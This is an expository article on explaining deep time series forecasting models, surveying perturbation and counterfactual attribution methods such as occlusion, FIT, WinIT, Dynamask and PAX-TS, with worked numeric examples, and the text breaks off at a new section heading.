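# Explaining deep sequence forecasting models: what counterfactual and perturbation methods can and cannot reveal about their predictions

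## Deep forecasters and two meanings of explaining a forecast

Time series forecasting predicts a quantity's future values from its past values. Grid operators forecast electricity demand, hydrologists forecast river flow, retailers forecast sales, and clinicians have begun to forecast blood pressure. The classical tools were linear statistical models with a handful of coefficients, from which an analyst could tell why a forecast was high or low. Deep neural networks can capture patterns that linear models miss, but they use thousands or millions of learned numbers, and an analyst can't tell directly from those numbers why the network made a particular forecast.

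People who act on a forecast often want to know the reason for it. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) gives the example of a grocer who orders stock item by item and risks rotting food from ordering too much or empty shelves from ordering too little. A high forecast could reflect growing demand for the item, a current promotion or the day of the week, and the grocer would like to know which.

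Two families of methods try to explain a trained network's forecast using only its inputs and outputs. Perturbation methods change parts of the input and record how the forecast moves. Counterfactual methods take a different forecast that the user specifies and search for a changed input that would produce it. Whether the results describe the network's internal computation is a separate and harder question.

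### The forecaster as a function

Write the past as a table $X$ with $L$ rows, one per time step, and $D$ columns, one per variable. A forecaster is a trained function $F$ from such a table to $H$ future values:

$$\hat{y} = F(X), \qquad X \in \mathbb{R}^{L \times D}, \qquad \hat{y} = (\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_H) \in \mathbb{R}^{H}$$

The table $X$ is the input window, and each entry $x_{t,v}$, the value of variable $v$ at time step $t$, is an input cell. $H$ is the horizon, and each $\hat{y}_\tau$ is the prediction for one horizon step. Some forecasters predict every variable and return an $H \times D$ table. Kechyn's forecaster takes 90 days of two variables, unit sales and a yes-or-no promotion flag, and predicts the next 16 days of sales. A single network handles 174,685 combinations of shop and item, so it also receives a short code that identifies the series.

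In *Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, Gasparin, Lukovic and Alippi (2019) use four days of quarter-hourly data to forecast the next day's electricity demand for a single house near Paris. Each forecast therefore has 384 input values and 96 outputs. Fully describing how much each input affects each output would take 36,864 numbers per forecast.

Training adjusts the network's weights to make the error, usually the squared difference between forecast and outcome, small on average over many past windows. This objective does not reward intermediate quantities that a person would recognise. It also constrains $F$ only on windows like those in the record. $F$ will still return numbers for a table unlike any the house has produced, but no training data constrains them.

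### Recurrent networks and dilated convolutions

A recurrent network processes the window one row at a time. It computes each hidden state $h_t$, a vector of numbers, from the previous state and the current row: $h_t = \phi(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)$, where $W$ and $U$ are learned weights and $\phi$ is a squashing function such as tanh. An output layer then turns the final state, $h_L$, into the forecast. All the information the forecast uses from the window therefore passes through this one vector, which Gasparin and colleagues describe as a lossy summary. This basic version of the network overwrites its whole state at every step. It is also hard to train because the gradients that guide the weight updates tend to vanish or explode over long sequences.

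The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from 1997, adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and edits it instead of overwriting it. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, write the update like this in their work on river flow:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{(forget gate)} \\
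i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{(input gate)} \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{(output gate)} \\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g) && \text{(candidate values)} \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t && \text{(cell state)} \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{(hidden state)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The function $\sigma$ maps its argument to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. So the forget gate sets how much of the old cell state remains, the input gate how much of the candidate enters, and the output gate how much of the result passes into the hidden state. Kratzert and colleagues compare the cells to the state variables of a conventional dynamical model, and give snow, which builds up and melts over long periods, as an example of a process that needs this kind of storage.

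If an LSTM's forget gate stays at 0.99 and nothing new comes in, about 40 percent of a memory cell's content survives 90 steps. At 0.9, less than 0.01 percent does. The gates depend on the input, however, so a late input cell can change how much of an early one survives. An input cell therefore has no fixed weight in the forecast, because its effect depends on the rest of the window.

Convolutional forecasters have no running state. Many of them descend from the network that van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016), in *WaveNet*, built to generate raw audio. Its basic operation slides a small filter of $k$ weights along the series. The convolution is causal, meaning that each output depends only on the present and the past, and it is dilated, meaning that the filter skips over values so that its $k$ inputs lie $d$ steps apart:

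$$z_s = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} w_j \, x_{s - d j}$$

Each layer reaches $(k-1)d$ steps further back than the layer below. The receptive field of the whole stack, the stretch of past that can affect one output, is $1 + \sum_\ell (k-1)\,d_\ell$ steps. Kechyn stacks eight layers with kernel size $k = 3$ and dilations that double from 1 to 128. The dilations sum to 255, so the receptive field is $1 + 2 \times 255 = 511$ steps. Without dilation, the same eight layers would have a receptive field of 17 steps. The 511 steps more than cover a 90-day window, and the last layer's two older inputs, 128 and 256 days back, always fall on the zeros that pad the window.

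An explanation that credits a cell outside the receptive field is wrong, because such a cell cannot affect the output. Being inside the receptive field means only that a cell could affect the output.

### Producing many steps

The simplest way to forecast $H$ steps is to have the output layer produce all $H$ values at once. Writers often call this direct forecasting, though Gasparin and colleagues reserve that term for a set of $H$ separate models, one per step. Both approaches compute every prediction directly from the observed window.

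Recursive forecasting trains a network to predict one step ahead. To forecast $H$ steps, it appends each prediction to the input window as if it were an observation, drops the oldest row and runs the network again, for $H$ runs in all. Errors in early predictions therefore carry into the inputs of later steps. Gasparin and colleagues tested a gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, on data from the house near Paris. It explained about 28 percent of the variance in the next day's demand when it predicted all 96 steps at once, and essentially none when it forecast recursively.

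An encoder-decoder uses two networks. The encoder compresses the window into a context vector $c$. The decoder then predicts the steps in order, computing each from the previous value, its own state and the context: $\hat{y}_\tau = g(\hat{y}_{\tau-1}, h_{\tau-1}, c)$. During training, the decoder often receives the true previous value, which is called teacher forcing. In use, it has only its own estimate, and this mismatch lets errors build up. Kechyn's forecaster predicts all 16 days at once, but the 2018 sales model it builds on used an encoder-decoder.

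The choice matters for explanation because it changes the paths through which inputs can affect outputs. When a forecaster feeds its predictions back in, yesterday's demand can affect the tenth prediction through any of the nine before it. These indirect paths don't exist in a forecaster that predicts every step at once.

### Tomorrow's electricity demand

Suppose a grid operator forecasts demand for each of tomorrow's 24 hours from the last four days of hourly demand and temperature, so that $L = 96$, $D = 2$ and $H = 24$. The forecast for 6 p.m. is 9,000 megawatts, and the operator wants to know how much yesterday evening's cold affected this forecast.

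A perturbation is a deliberate change to the input, made to see how it affects the forecast. For example, the operator might remove yesterday's 6 p.m. temperature. Every input cell must contain a number, so the operator has to substitute a replacement value, such as zero, an average, or a value from another day. Suppose the true reading was −5 °C, and replacing it with the average of 10 °C lowers the forecast by 300 megawatts, to 8,700. That difference is one possible attribution, a score for how much an input cell or group of cells contributed to a forecast. Replacing the reading with 0 °C might have lowered the forecast by only 100 megawatts, giving a score one-third as large for the same network and day.

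Another way to explain a forecast is to give a counterfactual input, a changed input window that produces a requested forecast. For example, the operator might ask what the last four days would have had to look like for the forecaster to keep tomorrow's peak under 8,500 megawatts. For a classifier, the request can simply be a different label. Because a forecast of 24 numbers has no label, *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Miliou and colleagues, 2023) sets a lower and an upper limit for every horizon step, and the new forecast must stay within this target band. Kechyn uses "counterfactual" differently, for a method that withholds groups of inputs and measures the change in the forecast, which is a perturbation method by the definitions above.

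Autocorrelation, the dependence of a series on its own earlier values, causes problems for both families. Demand at 6 p.m. resembles demand at 5 p.m. and demand at 6 p.m. the day before, so removing one reading leaves much of the same information in its neighbours. Setting one hour's demand to zero between two ordinary hours creates a window that the grid would almost never produce. The inputs that the data source could plausibly produce form the data manifold, or the support of the data. A careless perturbation immediately moves the input outside this set, into regions where training never constrained $F$.

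Researchers check attributions with deletion and insertion tests. A deletion test removes inputs in order of attributed importance and measures how fast the forecast changes or worsens, usually compared with removing them in random order. An insertion test starts from a window filled with replacement values, restores the real ones in the same order and measures how fast the original forecast returns.

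### Response and mechanism

Take two statements that someone might make about the operator's forecaster, supposing it is an LSTM:

- If yesterday evening had been five degrees colder, the 6 p.m. forecast would have been 100 megawatts higher.
- One entry of the cell state holds a running estimate of heating demand; cold evenings open its input gate, and the output layer adds the estimate to the evening hours.

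We can check the statement about the colder evening by changing the temperature and running the network. To check the statement about the cell state, we have to look inside the network and test whether that entry tracks heating demand, and whether changing it directly, with the input held fixed, changes the forecast for the evening hours.

An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it correctly predicts how the forecast changes when the input changes, and mechanistically faithful if it correctly describes the network's intermediate computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make this distinction for neural networks in general in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their behavioural notion requires only that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs. They call the mechanistic kind explanatory faithfulness, and it requires the intermediate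 values in the explanation to closely match the network's activations at each layer, over some distribution of data.

That last condition is easy to skip, and it also applies to behavioural claims. An explanation may predict the forecaster's responses very well on ordinary days but fail in a heatwave.

A complete and correct account of a model's steps also gets its outputs right, but an account that gets the outputs right can still be wrong about the steps, because two networks can return the same forecast for every window and compute it differently. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) therefore treats tests based on outputs as necessary but insufficient. In their survey of interpretability methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that attribution indicates which inputs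 matter to a prediction, but not necessarily how the model uses them. They recommend attribution for triage and debugging, and mechanistic analysis when a guarantee must cover untested inputs, though they warn that mechanistic analysis takes substantial resources and is often incomplete. A sound behavioural explanation may be enough for a grocer deciding how much milk to order.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

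An explanation can be faithful in either sense without identifying causes outside the network. For example, yesterday's 6 p.m. demand may well have a large attribution in the operator's forecast for tomorrow. If a steelworks had shut down for just that hour, the forecast would drop, but tomorrow's actual demand probably would not, because weather and habit drive demand on both days. Kechyn similarly notes that a large attribution to the promotion flag means that the model relies on the flag, but doesn't establish whether promotions increase grocery sales.

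Applied papers often treat a feature's score as a measure of its importance for the underlying phenomenon. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) quotes published examples and holds that any causal reading needs a separate, explicit causal model. Examining the network's internals does not remove the difficulty, because a model can behave identically to the phenomenon it predicts and still have a different internal structure, as *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues.

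A forecaster may also have learned very little about the world. In *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting*, Saidd (2026) trained nine kinds of network on hourly prices of currencies, cryptocurrencies and share indices. On average, the networks predicted the direction of the price correctly 50.08 percent of the time. Someone could explain such a network completely faithfully and still learn nothing about where prices are going.

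Analysts who want to learn about the data rather than the model need a different kind of attribution. If a forecasting model uses demand at 5 p.m. and ignores demand at 4 p.m., a score that is true to the model gives the 4 p.m. reading zero, while a score that is true to the data gives it some credit because it carries information about demand at 5 p.m. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither kind of score is right in general. They favour scores that are true to the model for credit-risk models and scores that are true to the data for biological discovery. A score that is true to the data still measures only association, so it does not establish causation.

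### Where the field stands

Most of these methods began with classifiers. *L2GTX* (2026) notes that many explainers for time series adapt techniques first developed for images or tables, treating single time steps or segments as the features. Wang and colleagues (2023) knew of no earlier definition of a counterfactual for a forecast over a horizon, although a few perturbation methods for forecasters already existed. Work on forecasters has grown since. *PAX-TS* (2025) designs perturbations specifically for forecasters. In *NVExplain*, Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) explain each horizon step separately, arguing that existing methods often ignore temporal dependence and give no such breakdown.

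The networks have since changed. According to Saidd, LSTMs were the default neural baseline from about 2017 to 2021. In Saidd's tests, a modern convolutional network had the lowest error in 18 of 24 comparisons. The runner-up was a transformer, which can relate each part of the window directly to every other part. According to *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (2026), mechanistic work on time series concentrates on foundation models, most of which are transformers. These are large networks that developers train once on many series and then apply to new ones. Recurrent and convolutional forecasters are still widely used but have received less of this attention.

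## Changing parts of the input and watching the forecast

The grid operator's test of yesterday's 6 p.m. temperature works for any set $S$ of input cells. The experimenter chooses a replacement value for each cell, runs the forecaster on the altered window and compares the new forecast with the old one. If $X_{S \leftarrow r}$ is the window with the cells in $S$ set to $r$, the basic score at horizon step $\tau$ is

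$$a_\tau(S) = F(X)_\tau - F(X_{S \leftarrow r})_\tau$$

A positive score means the real values gave a higher forecast than the replacements. The network's weights stay fixed, and the experimenter only needs to be able to run the network. Each run returns the forecast for all 24 horizon steps. The grid operator with 96 hours of demand and temperature therefore needs 193 runs to score every cell at every step, one for the original window and one for each of the 192 cells.

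The signed difference above shows the direction of the change in the forecast. Many methods use the absolute or squared difference instead, which loses the direction but stops rises and falls from cancelling out in an average. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) measures the change in the forecast's squared error against the actual outcome. This requires knowing the outcome, and it can lead to a different conclusion about a reading, which may push the forecast up strongly but make it less accurate.

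### The replacement value decides the score

Suppose a simple forecaster predicts tomorrow's temperature as 0.6 times today's plus 0.4 times yesterday's. Today was 22 °C and yesterday was 20 °C, so the forecast is 21.2 °C. Replacing today's value with zero lowers the forecast by 13.2 degrees. Replacing it with the long-run mean of 15 °C lowers the forecast by 4.2 degrees, and replacing it with yesterday's value lowers it by 1.2.

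The choice can also change which cell looks more important. If the day before yesterday was 12 °C, the scores for the two cells are:

| Replacement value | Fall in forecast when it replaces today's 22 °C | Fall in forecast when it replaces yesterday's 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 13.2 | 8.0 |
| Long-run mean (15 °C) | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Previous day's value | 1.2 | 3.2 |

Today's reading matters more in the top two rows and yesterday's in the bottom one, although the forecaster and the window are the same throughout. For a linear forecaster, a cell's score is $w(x - r)$, where $w$ is the forecaster's weight for that cell, $x$ is the cell's value, and $r$ is the replacement value the experimenter chooses. Each choice of $r$ compares the real day with a different alternative: a day at freezing point, a typical day, or a day no warmer than the one before. All the scores are correct, but they are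 hard to interpret without knowing the replacement value.

If the developers have standardised the data by rescaling each variable to have mean zero, replacing a cell with zero sets it to the variable's average, so the change is less drastic than it looks.

In real forecasters, some summaries of the scores depend less on the replacement values than individual scores do. Zhao and colleagues explained nine forecasters, three of them LSTMs, that each received 24 time steps of weather, electrical-transformer or exchange-rate data. They used Shapley values, which average a cell's effect over many orders of removal, to calculate the average centre of influence within the window. Replacing removed cells with random draws from the data instead of the training mean moved this centre by at most 1.4 steps. Replacing them with values predicted from the remaining cells moved it by about one step or less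 for eight of the nine forecasters, but by three steps for the exchange-rate LSTM. These are averages over many windows, so the scores within any one window could have changed much more.

### Single cells, shuffled values and whole windows

The oldest design is occlusion, which researchers first used on image classifiers by covering patches of a picture. For time series, it replaces one cell at a time. Because any single replacement value is arbitrary, a common version draws $K$ random values $r_1, \dots, r_K$ and averages the size of the change:

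$$a_{t,v} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left| F(X) - F\big(X_{(t,v) \leftarrow r_k}\big) \right|$$

*What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) uses occlusion as a baseline, drawing the replacement values from a uniform distribution. The paper also introduced augmented occlusion, which draws them from the recorded values of the same variable, so a heart rate is at least replaced by another heart rate.

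Permutation shuffles one cell's values among a batch of windows, so that today's temperature in one window is replaced by today's temperature from another. Every replacement is a value that really occurred, though it may not fit with the other values in its new window. Suppose the temperature forecaster receives 10, 14 and 21 °C in turn in place of today's 22 °C. The forecast falls by 7.2, 4.8 and 0.6 degrees, or 4.2 on average, the same as when the mean of 15 °C is used. The two results agree for linear forecasters, but in a nonlinear network the average response to many values can differ greatly from the response to their average.

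Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, tested occlusion and permutation on a regression function they had written by hand, so they knew which cells it used. The function summed the squares of a few cells in a window of 50 variables and 50 steps. Nearly every cell that either method scored highly was one the function used, but averaged over all possible cut-off scores, the methods found only about 15 percent of the cells in use. Part of this shortfall arises because the test expects a method to find every cell the function uses, however small its effect. A cell with a value of 0.1 adds just 0.01 to the sum, so a low score describes its effect correctly but still counts as a miss.

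A more serious weakness of replacing single cells is that it understates their importance when several carry the same information. Zhao and colleagues built an artificial task in which two inputs were nearly identical noisy copies of the signal that drove the target. When they removed one copy at a time, the two increases in error added up to only about half the increase from removing both together, because the remaining copy still carried the signal. Neighbouring hours of temperature cause the same problem because they are autocorrelated.

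Window occlusion deals with this by replacing a stretch of consecutive cells together. The set $S$ then holds, say, all temperatures from 4 p.m. to 9 p.m., and the formula stays the same. The experimenter now has to choose the length of the stretch as well, and the score no longer shows which hour within it mattered. The replacement needs care too, since filling a stretch with zeros or a mean usually creates a sudden jump at each end, and the forecaster may respond to the jump. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *ShapeX*, therefore draw a straight line between the values at the two ends:

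$$r_t = x_{t_0} + \frac{t - t_0}{t_1 - t_0}\,(x_{t_1} - x_{t_0}), \qquad t_0 \le t \le t_1$$

If demand was 7,000 megawatts at 4 p.m. and 9,000 at 7 p.m., the straight line between them gives about 7,667 at 5 p.m. and 8,333 at 6 p.m. This flattens any bump within the stretch but keeps the overall rise, so the score measures the effect of the bump alone. Huang and colleagues developed the method for classifiers and tested it only on classifiers.

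### Replacements from a learned generator

A more elaborate way to choose replacements is to train a second model, a generator, that produces plausible values for the missing cells. Tonekaboni and colleagues did this in Feature Importance in Time (FIT). They designed FIT for models that update a prediction whenever new readings arrive, such as an hourly estimate of a patient's risk of dying. It scores a group of readings $S$ at time $t$ by how much of the latest change in the prediction those readings explain:

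$$I(S,t) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{1:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{1:t-1})\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{1:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{1:t-1}, x_{S,t})\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$ measures how far the distribution $Q$ is from $P$, and is zero when they are the same. The left-hand divergence is the total shift that the new readings caused. The right-hand divergence is the shift that remains unexplained when the model receives only the readings in $S$. To estimate it, FIT keeps those readings and fills in that hour's other readings with samples from a recurrent generator, conditioned on the patient's past and the readings in $S$. It then runs the model on each sample and averages the predictions.

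For example, suppose a patient's estimated risk rises from 20 to 60 percent in an hour. The total shift is 0.38. If the new blood pressure alone would have brought the estimate to 50 percent, only 0.02 remains unexplained, and blood pressure scores 0.36. If the new temperature alone would have left the estimate at 20 percent, it scores zero. A reading that keeps the risk at 60 percent doesn't get a positive score either, because FIT explains changes in a prediction, not its level.

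Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on simulated data and on the MIMIC-III records of about 40,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. In one simulation, a hidden state determined which variable set the label, and each method had to identify that variable at the moment the state switched. FIT's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.17, where 1 is perfect, and no other method scored above 0.05. In an easier simulation, where a single spike changed the label, augmented occlusion did slightly better than FIT. All the models were classifiers, which supply the probability distributions that FIT's formula compares. A forecaster supplies them only if it predicts a full distribution rather than one number per horizon step.

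FIT also considers only the newest readings, so it misses causes that act with a delay. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, addressed this with a method called WinIT. It removes a variable over a whole stretch, from time $a$ up to the time $b$ of the prediction, and uses a generator to fill the stretch from what came before it. Let $i(S)_a^b$ be the resulting change in the prediction. The score for the single time step $a$ is a difference between two such removals:

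$$I(S,a,b) = i(S)_a^b - i(S)_{a+1}^b$$

The stretches differ only in whether they include step $a$. WinIT then averages the scores over the predictions made in the next several steps.

In the temperature example, suppose we use the simplest possible generator, which repeats the last known value. Removing today's reading replaces it with yesterday's 20 °C and changes the forecast by 1.2 degrees. Removing both days' readings replaces each with 12 °C and changes the forecast by 9.2 degrees, to 12 °C. Today's reading therefore scores 1.2 and yesterday's scores the difference, 8.0, although the forecaster puts more weight on today's. Replacing yesterday's reading alone with the previous day's value lowered the forecast by 3.2 degrees. The other 4.8 reflects how much yesterday's reading helps predict today's. WinIT scores thus combine the forecaster's use of a cell with how much the cell helps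 predict later cells, which makes them somewhat less true to the model and more true to the data.

This design works well when effects are delayed. Leung and colleagues simulated a label that changed two steps after a spike, and WinIT found the spike almost perfectly, with a precision-recall score of 0.996. FIT's score fell from 0.80 when the label changed immediately to 0.002 with the delay. They also used WinIT to explain an LSTM and a convolutional network on the hospital data, but all the models they tested were classifiers.

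### Searching for a mask

Occlusion tests the cells or windows that the experimenter picks. Crabbé and van der Schaar's method, Dynamask, searches for the important cells all at once. It gives each cell a number $m_{t,v}$ between 0 and 1 and uses it to mix the real value with a replacement:

$$x'_{t,v} = m_{t,v}\, x_{t,v} + (1 - m_{t,v})\, \mu_{t,v}, \qquad \mu_{t,v} = \frac{1}{2W+1} \sum_{t'=t-W}^{t+W} x_{t',v}$$

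A value of 1 leaves the cell alone, and a value of 0 replaces it with the average of the same variable over nearby steps. Crabbé and van der Schaar also propose a blur that widens as $m$ falls, and an average that uses only earlier steps. For a forecaster, Dynamask finds the table of numbers $M$, the mask, that minimises

$$\| F(X') - F(X) \|^2 + \lambda_a \, \| \mathrm{sort}(M) - r_a \|^2 + \lambda_c \sum_{t,v} | m_{t+1,v} - m_{t,v} |$$

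The first term keeps the forecast close to the original. In the middle term, $r_a$ is a list of zeros followed by ones, where the ones make up a chosen fraction $a$. This term pushes the mask to keep that fraction of the cells and blur the rest. The last term penalizes switching the mask on and off between neighbouring steps. A user can then look for the smallest fraction $a$ that still reproduces the forecast to within a set error. The search uses derivatives of the forecast with respect to the inputs, so it requires more access to the network than occlusion.

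Crabbé and van der Schaar ran Dynamask on the switching-state simulation and found that it marked 32 percent of the cells as important, close to the correct third. FIT's clearest success had been on the same simulation, but in this test its precision was lower than plain occlusion's, 0.44 against 0.63. This may be because the two studies defined importance differently. Tonekaboni and colleagues had counted a cell as important only when the state switched, whereas Crabbé and van der Schaar counted the variable that set the label at every step. Apart from their hand-written function, they tested Dynamask only on classifiers, so they did not show how it works on a trained forecaster.

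Dynamask's use of local averages as replacements also causes problems. If a temperature rises steadily, each reading is about equal to the average of its neighbours. Blurring it changes almost nothing, so the mask can mark it as unimportant even if the forecaster relies on it heavily. Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, describes the opposite problem in a series with regular spikes. Averaging away one spike leaves a gap in the pattern, and the prediction may change because of that gap, which makes an uninformative spike look important.

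Enguehard therefore trained a small recurrent network, $N$, to supply the replacements while the mask was being fitted:

$$x' = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot N(x), \qquad \min_{m,\,N}\; \lambda_1 \|m\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|N(x)\|_1 + \mathcal{L}\big(F(x), F(x')\big)$$

The $\lambda_1$ term rewards replacing as many cells as possible, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ keeps the prediction the same. These two terms alone allow a useless solution in which $N$ copies the input and the mask marks nothing as important. The $\lambda_2$ term prevents this by pulling the replacements towards zero. In Enguehard's tests on simulated data, reducing $\lambda_2$ from 1 to 0.1 cut the average share of important cells found from 0.75 to 0.08.

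With the standard settings, Enguehard's method did better than Dynamask on both simulated and hospital data, again with classifiers only. Replacing the top fifth of cells with zeros changed the predictions much more when Enguehard's method had chosen the cells, with a cross-entropy of 0.318 against 0.106 for Dynamask. But a version that learned only the mask and always used zero as the replacement reached 0.305, so most of the improvement on this test did not depend on learning the replacements. The test also favours both versions because it fills the deleted cells with zero, which one version uses as its replacement and the other is penalised for moving away from. When the test filled the same cells with each patient's own average, the full method's cross-entropy dropped from 0.318 to 0.118.

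Both Dynamask and Enguehard's main method search for cells that are enough to preserve a prediction. One can also search for the cells whose removal changes it most. The two searches can select different cells when some are redundant. If either of two readings is enough to preserve the forecast, the first search needs to keep only one, but the second has to remove both. When Enguehard tried a version of the second search, average precision dropped from 0.89 to 0.35.

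*CGS-Mask* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) adapts the second search to windows. Its masks consist of strips of consecutive time steps that are either fully replaced or left alone. A genetic algorithm, which needs no derivatives, starts with random strips, then repeatedly recombines, replaces and shifts them, favouring those that change the output most. One of the four real datasets involved predicting a house's energy use, so this is one of the few mask methods tested on a task close to forecasting. With a tenth of the input masked, the squared change in the prediction was 131 for CGS-Mask and 121 for Dynamask. Lu and colleagues also showed masks to 254 people, and more than 65 percent ranked the strips as the most helpful of six kinds of explanation.

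Masks of this kind don't show whether a cell raised or lowered the prediction, as Enguehard acknowledges. The grid operator would learn that last night's temperature mattered, but would have to change it and rerun the forecaster to see the direction of its effect.

### Small shifts made for forecasters

The method in *PAX-TS* does not remove anything. It nudges part of the window up or down by a few percent and measures how strongly the forecast responds. Moving one cell alone would create an artificial spike, so the method moves the neighbours too, by smaller amounts. To perturb the series around time $t$ by a fraction $\alpha$, it sets

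$$x'_i = x_i + \alpha\, w_p\, w_a\, x_i, \qquad w_p = \exp\!\left[-s\left(\frac{i-t}{w}\right)^{2}\right] \text{ for } |i-t| \le w, \qquad w_a = \frac{\min(x_i, x_t)}{\max(x_i, x_t) + \epsilon}$$

The weight $w_p$ shrinks with distance from $t$ and is zero beyond $w$ steps. The weight $w_a$ shrinks when the neighbour's value differs greatly from the value at $t$, and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The experiments use $w = 2$, $s = 1$ and six values of $\alpha$: plus and minus 1, 5 and 10 percent. For each, the method calculates a change ratio:

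$$r = \frac{\pi(F(X')) - \pi(F(X))}{\mathrm{dist}(X, X')}$$

The function $\pi$ picks out the property of the forecast that the user cares about, such as its maximum, its trend or its value at one horizon step. The method averages the ratios over the six shifts, reversing the sign for downward ones. According to *PAX-TS*, early experiments gave ratios that hardly varied with the size of the shift, so a few sizes are enough.

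This ratio differs from a removal score. In the linear example, removing a cell gives a score of $w(x - r)$, which is zero if the cell already equals its replacement. If only that cell is shifted slightly, the ratio is its weight $w$, even if today's temperature is ordinary. A grocer who wants to know why tomorrow's forecast is unusually high needs a comparison with some ordinary day, while the response to a small shift shows what would happen if sales rose slightly. Small shifts don't require a replacement value, but they can miss behaviour that appears only with larger changes, such as a surge in heating demand below a certain temperature.

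The smoothing also mixes the credit given to neighbouring cells. In the two-day forecaster, raising today's 22 °C by 10 percent also raises yesterday's 20 °C by about 7 percent. With Euclidean distance, the change ratio is 0.72 for today and 0.68 for yesterday, although the real weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The formula also assumes positive values. Because the shift is a percentage, it does not change a cell that holds zero, such as a promotion flag on a day without a promotion.

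Users can apply the method at three levels of detail. The finest gives each input step a score for its effect on one property of one forecast. The middle level produces a heatmap with input steps on one axis and forecast steps on the other. The coarsest averages over time to show which variables affect which. Users can also perturb the whole input window, for instance by raising its mean, increasing its variance or tilting its trend. In one example using daily transactions, raising the input's mean, variance or trend raised the forecast's maximum more effectively than raising the input's maximum did.

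The experiments cover seven forecasters and ten datasets, with 20 input steps and 20 horizon steps. One of the seven is recurrent and none is convolutional. On monthly rainfall in Mumbai, the heatmap for the recurrent network, SegRNN, was a single vertical line, which means that the whole forecast depended on the last month. The heatmap for a more accurate transformer showed diagonals at multiples of twelve months, as one would expect from seasonal data. The paper sorts 60 pairs of forecaster and dataset by the pattern in their heatmaps and compares their errors, with 1 equal to the error of a naive forecast:

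| Pattern in the heatmap | Number of pairs | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Separate regions of positive and negative response | 5 | 0.29 |
| Diagonals across the whole input | 12 | 0.42 |
| Diagonals over the last season only | 6 | 0.46 |
| Other | 5 | 0.71 |
| Last time step only | 24 | 0.96 |
| Nearly all positive or all negative | 8 | 0.97 |

As expected, forecasters that respond only to the last step perform like a naive forecast. The table shows that the heatmaps distinguish good forecasters from poor ones, but it does not test whether any particular heatmap is right. Zhao and colleagues checked this more directly by training an LSTM on artificial data in which two variables mattered only around steps 9 and 17 of the window. The method from *PAX-TS* ranked those two variables highest and put their influence at steps 9.4 and 15.2 on average. On real data, how it compares with other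 methods again depends on the replacement value. Zhao and colleagues' own ranking of cells beat the *PAX-TS* method in 24 of 27 deletion tests when the deleted cells were filled with the training mean, but in only 3 of 27 when they were filled with values predicted from the remaining cells.

### How a change travels through each network

All these methods treat the forecaster as a function from input to output, but the architecture affects what they find. In a recurrent network, changing an input cell at step $s$ can alter every hidden state from $s$ onwards, but not the earlier ones. The network then combines the same later inputs with a different state, so a cell's score includes its effect on how the network processes those inputs.

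In a recurrent network with one hidden number, $h_t = \tanh(h_{t-1} + x_t)$, the effect of changing one input can depend on the others. With $h_0 = 0$ and inputs of 1 and then 0, the final state is 0.64. Changing the first input to 0 lowers the final state to 0, an effect of 0.64. If the second input is 3 instead, the final state is 0.999 with a first input of 1 and 0.995 with a first input of 0, so the effect is only 0.004. The large second input pushes tanh close to its limit of 1, where the earlier difference hardly shows. An LSTM's forget gate can also reduce the effect of an earlier input.

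Recurrent networks differ in how much they depend on recent inputs. Enguehard's hospital model, which used a gated recurrent unit on 48 hours of readings, depended mostly on the latest ones. Masking the last 12 hours turned every prediction of death into a prediction of survival, while masking early hours changed little. In Zhao and colleagues' three LSTM forecasters, the influence of the inputs was spread much more evenly across time. Its centre lay between steps 12.5 and 14.3 of a 24-step window, and an even spread would put it at 11.5.

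In a convolutional network, cells outside the receptive field score exactly zero, whatever values replace them. Suppose the grid operator's forecaster has four layers with kernel size 3 and dilations of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and computes the forecast from the last position. Its receptive field is $1 + 2 \times 15 = 31$ hours. The other 65 hours of the four-day window contain 130 of the 192 cells, and we know these score zero without running the model.

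These known zeros provide a check on an explanation method. Simple occlusion passes automatically. The smoothed shifts in *PAX-TS* can fail near the boundary, because perturbing an hour just outside the receptive field also changes the values of hours just inside it. WinIT can fail much further away, because removing an early reading changes what the generator fills in for later hours, which the network does use. The resulting nonzero score may reflect real information in the data, but it wrongly describes which cells the network uses.

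The zeros also depend on the whole forecaster, not just its convolutional layers. Many forecasters subtract the window's average from every value before the first layer. Changing any one of the 96 hours then changes the average, and therefore every number the convolutions receive.

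## Attributing a forecast of many steps

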